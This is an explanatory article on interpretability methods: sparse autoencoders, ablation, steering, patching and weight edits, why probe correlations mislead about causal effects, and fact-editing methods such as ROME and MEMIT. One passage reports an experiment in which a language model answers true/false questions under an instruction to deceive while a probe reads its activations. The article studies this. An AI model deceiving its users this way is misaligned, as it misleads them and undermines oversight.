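# Combining interpretable feature discovery with causal model editing to test hypotheses about neural network behaviour

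## Features, interventions and weight edits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Researchers have built two kinds of tool for this, mostly in separate lines of work. Some tools find patterns inside the network that a person can recognise, such as one that appears whenever a photograph contains blue feathers. Others change the network's behaviour by altering its internal numbers while it runs or by rewriting its stored parameters. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that existing methods offered either recognisable patterns with no way to test what they cause, or edits with no readable account of why they work. An experiment needs both, because researchers start from a guess about what an internal pattern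 stands for and what it does, then change that pattern and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the guess implies.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) studies an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, including churches, petrol pumps and golf balls. Given a photograph of both a church and a golf ball, the classifier labelled it "Church", and a heat map of the image regions behind that label fell mostly on the tower. The classifier may recognise churches by their towers, but this hypothesis still needs to be tested.

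### Activations, weights and logits

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each position in the list is a neuron. In ResNet-18, one of the networks that Flovik edited, the activation just before the final layer holds 512 numbers. The weights are the numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. Activations change with each photograph, but weights stay fixed after training unless someone edits them.

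The last layer of a classifier usually does nothing more than multiply and add:

$$z = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the incoming activation, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class, $b$ holds one constant per class, and $z$ holds the logits, which are the classes' raw scores. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit for "church" is $w_{\text{church}} \cdot x + b_{\text{church}}$, where the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products. If towers affect the prediction, $x$ must contain some information about them.

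Some neurons respond to a recognizable concept. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared the neurons of a scene classifier with 1,825 visual concepts and found one that responds to airplanes, although the training data contained no labels for objects. Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in the image classifier ResNet50. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Polysemantic neurons make experiments hard to interpret, because switching off the second neuron to study clock faces also disturbs how the network handles birds.

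The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. With three concepts and two neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one concept. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, a fixed mixture of many neurons, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, a concept such as a tower is more likely to correspond to a direction than to a single neuron.

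### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

To look for such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves. In the version that Stevens and colleagues used, the encoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

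and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit $k$ of the dictionary is a latent, and $f_k$ is its strength on this input. Its decoder direction, $d_k$, is the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Stevens and colleagues gave their dictionary 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of values in the activation.

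Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small, averaged over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k |f_k|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the copy departs from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the latents, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, too many for anyone to interpret. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but, as Barez and colleagues explain, a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so it gives gradient-based training no signal. However, the SAE can lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by shrinking every $f_k$ and lengthening every $d_k$ to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at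 one.

This loss has no term for towers. A person or a language model names a latent after training by looking at the images on which it is strongest and proposing what they have in common. A latent with such a proposed meaning is called a feature. The proposed meaning may be wrong. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored the latents of image SAEs by how well a language model could predict their activity from their proposed descriptions. The standard measures of interpretability correlated neither with that score nor with one another. Calling a latent "tower" is therefore a guess, and the claim that the classifier uses it for churches is a further guess that depends on the first.

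An SAE's reconstruction is also never perfect. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to avoid SAEs in *DUNE*, and instead split a neuron's incoming weights into parts that add up exactly to the original. Stevens and colleagues keep the SAE but store its error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, then edit the chosen latents and add $e$ back afterwards, so that whatever the SAE failed to capture stays unchanged.

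With the error included, the church logit becomes a sum in which latent $k$ contributes $f_k\,(w_{\text{church}} \cdot d_k)$. In an invented example, the church logit on one photograph is 9 and the petrol pump logit, the runner-up, is 5. The tower latent $t$ has strength 4. Its direction has a weight of 1.5 towards "church" and 0.25 towards "petrol pump", so it contributes 6 of the church logit's 9 points and 1 of the petrol pump logit's 5.

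### Observing and intervening

Suppose that the tower latent is active on nearly every church in the test set. That is an observation, and it would hold just as well if $w_{\text{church}} \cdot d_t$ were zero and the last layer took no account of the latent in scoring churches. An intervention keeps the photograph the same, forces the latent to another value, and records what happens to the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the quantity of interest as an indirect effect, which for the tower latent is

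$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid f_t = v_1) - m(x \mid do(f_t = v_2))$$

where $x$ now stands for the input photograph, $m$ is some measure of the output such as the church logit, $v_1$ is the value that the latent takes by itself, and $do$ marks a value that the experimenter has imposed.

Even a perfect SAE does not measure what changing a feature's direction would do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used a toy network whose true features were known in advance, and one SAE recovered them with a precision of 1.00. The paper still calls that result correlational, because it shows only where a direction points.

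Bau and colleagues went from interpreting single neurons to intervening on them. In their scene classifier, the four neurons that mattered most to the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting those four of the layer's 512 neurons to zero cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Setting the top twenty to zero cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the 492 neurons that mattered least to ski resorts lowered ski-resort accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. This is a good early example of causal evidence about interpretable features, though it depended on finding neurons that could be interpreted individually.

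### Ablation, steering, patching and weight edits

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For the tower latent,

$$x' = x - f_t\, d_t, \qquad \Delta z = -f_t\, W d_t$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits. The church falls from 9 to 3, the petrol pump from 5 to 4, and the classifier changes its answer. Zero is only one possible reference value, however. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list the average over a dataset as another common choice. If the tower latent averages 1, setting it to that average leaves the church at 4.5 and the pump at 4.25, and the answer stays "church". The same photograph and the same latent give opposite verdicts, so a report of an ablation has to state the value used.

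Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \beta\, d_t, \qquad \Delta z = \beta\, W d_t$$

Steering allows the opposite test, on images where the feature is absent. With $\beta = 4$, a photograph of a golf ball gains 6 points for "church". But a large enough $\beta$ will make the network classify almost any photograph as a church, along any direction that favours churches over the other classes, so this reveals little about how the network treats ordinary photographs. The sign of $\beta$ also matters. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the first version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction. On a network where the SAE had found a feature's exact opposite, the output layer clipped the result and the measured effect was 0.0.

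Activation patching takes the new value from a second input, the donor:

$$x' = x + (f_t^{\text{donor}} - f_t)\, d_t, \qquad \Delta z = (f_t^{\text{donor}} - f_t)\, W d_t$$

A church without a tower would be a good donor. If its tower latent is 0.5, patching in that value lowers the church logit to 3.75 and the pump logit to about 4.1. An advantage of patching is that the network actually produces the value 0.5, whereas it may never produce zero. Patching also works on whole components. Cirillo and colleagues used a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in its first block with the output it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Each patch requires a run of the model, so researchers with thousands of candidates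 often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effects from a gradient.

A weight edit changes the parameters themselves:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta z = \Delta W\, x$$

If $d_t$ has length one, setting $\Delta W = -(W d_t)\, d_t^{\top}$ makes the last layer insensitive to the tower direction and gives $\Delta z = -(d_t \cdot x)\, W d_t$. The ablation has the same form, but with the latent's strength $f_t$ in place of $d_t \cdot x$, the activation's full component along that direction. Because decoder directions are not exactly orthogonal, $d_t \cdot x$ also includes small contributions from other latents, perhaps one for chimneys. The edit also applies to every later photograph. For both reasons, off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause, are worth measuring across all ten classes.

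### From an edit to a test

Testing a hypothesis with an edit takes four steps. First, the researcher proposes a feature and its role, for example that latent $t$ responds to towers and that the classifier relies on it to recognise churches. Second, before changing anything, the researcher predicts that setting the latent to zero will lower accuracy on churches with visible towers, lower it much less on churches photographed from the inside, and barely affect it on golf balls. Third, the researcher makes the edit. Fourth, the researcher compares the result with the prediction and with a control edit.

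For an edit to the last layer, simple arithmetic gives the change in each logit. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how much other evidence each photograph contains, such as stained glass or a graveyard. If the edit is to an earlier layer, later layers can amplify, cancel or reroute the change, so even its effect on the logits has to be measured by experiment.

The control edit is needed because any large enough edit damages a network. It applies a change of matched size along a random or unrelated direction, and only the difference between the two effects is attributed to the feature. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds its control from other latents, adding them in random order until the vector they remove is about as long as the one under test. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026)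 compared each real patch with 32 random patches of identical length, to test whether size alone could produce the effect, and with one patch that carried the wrong content. It also ran four patches that should change nothing, to expose any fault in the patching code.

Interventions can be matched in size in more than one way, and the choice can affect how they compare. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) patched the latents that a language model uses to choose between "is" and "are". They computed the latent strengths in two ways and rescaled the second patch to match the first, either in length or in how far it shifted the model's output probabilities. On 304 new inputs, the first patch flipped the answer 175 times. The length-matched patch lost 11 of those flips and gained one elsewhere, while the output-matched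 patch agreed with the first on every input. The gap is small, but it falls on inputs where the answer was close to flipping, where a yes-or-no verdict is most fragile.

The clearest evidence against the suspicion about the classifier would be that it still classifies churches with towers as churches when the tower latent is set to zero. A steep drop in accuracy would be weak evidence for the suspicion if a random edit of the same size caused a similar drop, or if accuracy on golf balls fell as much. A null result would not rule the suspicion out, since the latent may be mislabelled or a second latent may also represent towers. Flovik ran a version of the test by scaling weights in the last layer. Suppressing a feature that responded to towers left accuracy on churches largely unaffected but lowered it on petrol pumps.

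## Why finding a feature does not show what it does

Mismatches like the one Flovik found between a tower feature and its effect on churches are common. The usual methods for finding a feature record how its strength varies over ordinary inputs, but an edit can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces.

Most research on the gap between finding a feature and showing what it does uses language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes an activation at each token's position and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

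### How researchers pick latents

An SAE may have a hundred thousand latents, so researchers need a way to choose among them. The simplest is to go by the meanings proposed from each latent's top examples. Other methods start from a behaviour and score each latent by how closely its strength is associated with that behaviour. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), for example, ranks latents by their correlation with a measure of whether the model answered correctly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four scores. The first two are the differences in a latent's average strength and in how often it is active between examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not. The third combines these two differences, and the fourth is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the latent's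 strength reduces uncertainty about the behaviour.

All of these scores come from runs of the unedited network. Liu and colleagues tested whether high-scoring latents also steer strongly in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They steered with the top 100 latents, then with 32 mixed sets, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the original 100. Going further down the ranking soon stopped helping and sometimes made steering worse. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a similar problem with mutual information, which can select more than 50 latents in a single layer, many of which have little effect on the output.

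### Probes and saliency maps

A linear probe is a small model that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If the probe is accurate, the activation contains the information, but later layers may still ignore it. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers using probes often did not test their causal claims, and that a probe may pick up a different property from the one intended. Elazar and colleagues addressed the lack of causal testing in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the information's importance to the task.

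Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on the larger Gemma-2-9B. The model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive, while a probe for truth read its activations. They ranked an SAE's latents twice, first by how closely each latent's decoder direction aligned with the probe, then by a gradient measure of how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

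Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of latents. Ablating 16 latents that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Groups of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and random groups 1%. Yet the probe-only latents shifted the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared ones did. The difference in changed answers was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The ablation also did not make the model more truthful. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not that was correct.

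Saliency maps, such as the heat map of the church, have a related weakness. Many use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which partly reflects how the classifier would respond to images unlike any real photograph. Anders and colleagues argued from this in 2020 that classifiers can give the same outputs on natural images and still have different gradients. Even an accurate map doesn't show which concept the classifier used, since a bright patch over a tower could reflect its shape, its stonework or its outline against the sky. Mueller and colleagues treat such maps mainly as a source of hypotheses.

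### The effect of an edit and the effect a probe implies

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, put the gap into mathematical form. Let $H$ hold the activations at every token position after the first, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, here the log-probability of the correct answer. An edit $\Delta(H)$ changes the activations to $H + \Delta(H)$. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how steeply the output rises as each number in $H$ increases. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution as

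$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. The edit is the same on every prompt for steering, but varies with the latent's strength for ablation. In both cases $\alpha$ estimates the average effect of the edit from one backward pass per prompt, as attribution patching does.

To find what observation alone would suggest, they fit a probe. Let $S = d_j \cdot h$ be the score of latent $j$, where $d_j$ is its decoder direction and $h$ is the activation at the last token. Fitting a straight line to the observed outputs $Y$ across prompts gives the slope $\beta$, and from it an implied effect:

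$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(S, Y)}{\operatorname{var}(S)}, \qquad \rho(\Delta) = m\,\beta$$

Here $m$ is the average change in the score caused by the edit. The implied effect $\rho$ would be right if moving along the line from one prompt to another had the same result as editing a single prompt. A correlation or a class-mean difference would have the same problem, because for a given latent and target each is a rescaled version of $\beta$.

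### Why observations cannot settle the effect

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and the output is the second number, $F(x) = x_2$. A probe on the first number finds a slope of 1, which implies that raising the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1. But the output depends only on the second number, so steering the first has no effect: the dot product of the edit, $(1, 0)$, and the gradient, $(0, 1)$, is zero.

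Now take another network whose output is the first number. It gives the same output as the original on every activation that ever occurs, so every correlation, probe coefficient and class mean is the same for both. Yet in this network the steering edit raises the output by 1. The same holds for any network of the form

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The extra term is zero whenever the two numbers are equal, and the steering effect is $t$, which can be any number, positive or negative.

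Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $V$ be the set of all linear combinations of the differences between observed activations. If the average edit has any component outside $V$, then for any chosen effect, some function matches every observation and gives the edit that effect. This assumes that such functions are among those under consideration. Ruling them out requires knowledge of the network beyond the observations.

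Almost every edit in the experiments left the observed span. Each comparison used at most eleven prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, while an activation at a single position has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. For a typical latent, more than 99.9% of the steering edit's length lay outside $V$. Larger groups would span more directions, so this figure describes the samples and not everything the models could do. A researcher with access to the weights can still learn about an edit's effect by computing the actual network's gradient, which the observations alone do not provide.

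### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues also split the difference between the probe's implied effect and the attribution into three exact terms. Let $\bar{u}$ be the average edit and $\gamma$ the average gradient. Let $v = m \operatorname{cov}(H, S)/\operatorname{var}(S)$ be the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies a change of $m$ in the probe's score. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

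$$s = \rho - v \cdot \gamma, \qquad c = (v - \bar{u}) \cdot \gamma, \qquad e = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar{u}) \cdot (\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]$$

The terms add up because $\alpha = \bar{u} \cdot \gamma + e$.

The Stein residual, $s$, reflects curvature. A probe fits one straight line across prompts, while the effect of a small edit depends on the local slope at each prompt. If an activation is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and the output is its cube, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both, so an edit that adds 1 has $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$. The residual is zero if the output is a linear function of the activation, or if the activations follow a normal distribution with variation in every direction.

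The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises because natural variation changes many things together, while an edit changes only some of them. In the example of the two equal numbers, it accounts for the whole gap, because $v$ is $(1, 1)$, the edit is $(1, 0)$, and the network responds only to the second number, which the edit leaves unchanged. In a language model, the omitted variable may be at another token. For example, a latent might be active on "Turkey" early in a sentence but inactive on the last token. A probe that reads only the last token then implies that ablating the latent has no effect, whatever the real effect is.

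The edit–gradient covariance, $e$, matters for ablation, where the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity can rise together. Suppose an activation $x$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the output is $x^2/4$, and ablation sets $x$ to zero. Ablation changes nothing when $x$ is already 0. When $x$ is 2, the edit is $-2$ and the slope of the output is 1, so the estimated effect is $-2$. The average over the two cases is $-1$. Multiplying the average edit, $-1$, by a probe's slope of one half gives only $-0.5$. The covariance can be large for latents that are rarely active, because ablation then makes a large edit on a few prompts and none on the rest. For steering, the covariance is zero because every prompt receives the same edit.

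### Measurements in four language models

Guo and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms, and adding or subtracting numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure the latents' effects. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted across all prompts would mostly pick up differences between answers. Their main method for choosing latents was FDFI, an observational importance score that accounts for correlations between latents.

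| Model | Pairs of latent and task | Median attribution, as a share of the probe coefficient | Ablations where the gradient gives the right sign | Ablations where the probe gives the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

A probe coefficient was therefore typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution for the same steering edit. Random error in the coefficients does not explain this gap. Guo and colleagues simulated the effect of noise if the two quantities were equal, and none of 20,000 simulations gave a median ratio of attribution to coefficient as small as the one they observed.

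They also carried out the edits, steering by a small amount in both directions for 380 pairs chosen for their large probe coefficients. In every case, the attribution was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was, and the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The size of the probe's error is more informative than the attribution's success, which is close to guaranteed because a gradient is by definition the limit of this measurement as the step shrinks.

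Ablation is a harder test because it removes a latent's whole contribution. The signs in the table cover ablations that had some effect. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive on the last token, so many of its failures are predictions of no change, not of change in the wrong direction. The gradient also predicts signs better than sizes. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.94 or above in GPT-2 and Llama, but at only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

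For example, given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI ranked latent 102779 first among the 39 latents it selected for the task, but ablating it only moved the probability to 0.353. Ablating latent 99439, ranked 23rd, raised the probability to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes fairly accurately. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better on the task, so it illustrates the gap between a latent's rank and its effect but adds little evidence for it.

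The attribution also affects which latents a researcher would choose. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues looked for the latent with the largest steering response when each was added at its highest observed strength. The attribution ranked that latent first in 16 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1, while random choice would succeed in about 3. They also ablated sets of up to ten latents on prompts not used to choose them. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 cases. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the average advantage was not clearly different from zero. The attribution's success is not surprising, since it selects for large estimated effects, and an editor does not always want a large effect on one answer's probability.

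The attribution's main limitation is that it assumes the output changes in proportion to the size of the edit. When Guo and colleagues steered by a latent's highest observed strength, the actual effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 4 to 24% of the FDFI latents, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the share rose to 65 to 74%. The predictions can also fail when edits are combined. On a prompt about Italy, the summed gradient predictions for two sets of ten latents implied that ablating either set would make "Italian" more likely, but both ablations made it less likely. The study also covers only one layer per model, and few latents for Llama. Guo and colleagues planned the small-step steering and the single-latent ablations in advance, but they designed the larger steps and the comparisons between selection rules after seeing the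 aggregate results.

### Latents that respond and latents that drive

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, had already raised doubts about steering with latents. It tested methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models, with the concepts taken from automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and steer the model's answers towards it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

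Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of 0.894. SAE latents scored 0.165. Even a very simple method scored higher than the latents, at 0.239. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the difference to the activations while the model runs.

The benchmark also shows that detection scores are a poor guide to steering scores. Linear probes scored 0.940 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This was close to the best result, but their steering score was only 0.098. Wu and colleagues then used labelled examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

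In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that the benchmark used the wrong latents for steering. They distinguish latents that respond to patterns in the input from latents that drive the output. To tell them apart, they first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation into token scores, and list the 20 tokens the latent appears to promote.

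The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the latent, and look at the list's highest-ranked token in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the output score is the increase in

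$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Moderate steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of variants of "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Across the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled from two Gemma models, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, and few latents scored high on both.

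Arad and colleagues then steered on the AxBench concepts using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average was 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. These averages are close to the score of about 0.6 for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but still far below the score for prompting. Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. Arad and colleagues' run scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, perhaps because they used different instructions or because the model acting as judge is inconsistent. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods' scores cover the full set. These results show that some latents steer well and that a brief intervention can find them, but not that an SAE has a good steering latent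 for every concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), however, found in *Steering LLMs?* that careful observation was mostly enough to find latents that could steer. They matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. These latents steered about as well as LoRA on several sites. The researchers had also filtered the latents by output score, but dropping that filter made only a modest difference, which surprised them. Their result is compatible with Guo and colleagues' theorem, under which correlation and effect can coincide but need not. Keeping only the best matches also made the task easier than AxBench's, where the concepts were fixed in advance.

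### What observation is still good for

Observation is enough for some purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether a text mentions a concept can use a probe or a difference of averages, both of which scored about 0.94 in AxBench. This task does not require knowing whether the model acts on that information.

Observation also narrows the search. Liu and colleagues treat a latent's score as informative on average, although the exact ranking is unreliable. The ranking is unreliable partly because an SAE often splits one concept across several similar latents, only some of which score highly. Adding close neighbours of the top latents to the selection usually improved steering, though often by only a point or two. In one task, the success rate for making Llama-2-7B's answers less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

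Researchers also rely on observation to work out what a feature means. A gradient can be used to rank latents by their effect on an answer, as in sparse feature circuits, but the ranking does not show what any of them represents. Guo and colleagues recommend using discovery scores to pick candidates and making a separate estimate for each intended edit.

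## Why a successful edit does not explain the model

An edit can have exactly the intended effect even when the person making it doesn't know which concepts the network uses. Many examples come from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact in a language model without retraining it, for instance so that it places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), mainly as a tool for studying how a model stores facts.

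### How ROME rewrites a fact

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's activation into a longer vector, $k$. The second, $W$, produces the vector $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the activation. Meng, Bau and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory, in which $k$ is a key that encodes a subject and $v$ is a value that holds facts about it.

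To decide which layer to edit, they used causal tracing, which takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name, so that the model usually loses the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation, $h$, to its value from the first. The effect of that activation is

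$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng, Bau and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

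ROME edits one of these layers in three steps. It computes the subject's key, $k_*$, by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at the last token of the name. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. Finally, it changes $W$ so that the key retrieves the new value:

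$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are existing keys sampled from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the change depend less on directions where those keys have large components. The change has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction and alters the output along a single direction.

### A worked example

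In their *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) give a simpler version of the update that leaves out $C$:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Suppose that $W$ is the two-dimensional identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The key is $(1,1)$ and the wanted output is $(-1,1)$. The current output is $(1,1)$, so the numerator starts with the difference $(-2,0)$, and $k_*^{\top}k_* = 2$. The result is

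$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns $(1,1)$ into $(-1,1)$, as intended. It also turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,0)$, although nobody asked for that.

This calculation doesn't involve any concepts. The formula gives the wanted output for any matrix, any wanted output and any nonzero key, so we learn nothing from its success about what $W$ held before. In a real model, the search for $v_*$ can fail, so its success is slightly more informative. It shows that later layers can turn some vector at this point into the answer "Paris", but not that they normally get their answer from there.

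### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes thousands together. It stacks the new keys and values into matrices $K_1$ and $V_1$ and computes

$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $C_0$ is a weighted version of $C$. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise between new and old associations. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in the model GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when the researchers applied ROME repeatedly.

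AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove the compromise between adding new facts and preserving old ones. It multiplies the weight change $\Delta W$ by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ holds the keys of 100,000 facts to preserve. The edited matrix gives the same output as the original $W$ for all of those keys, because $(W + \Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0$.

Suppose the memory already holds nine keys equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. AlphaEdit needs a direction that no existing key uses, and here there is none. In practice, it also counts directions that the keys use only a little as unused, so suppose it treats $(0,1)$ this way.

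| Edit | Output for (1,1), where the target is (−1,1) | Output for (1,0) | Output for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Simplified update | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| ROME | (−1, 1) | (0.8, 0) | (−1.8, 1) |
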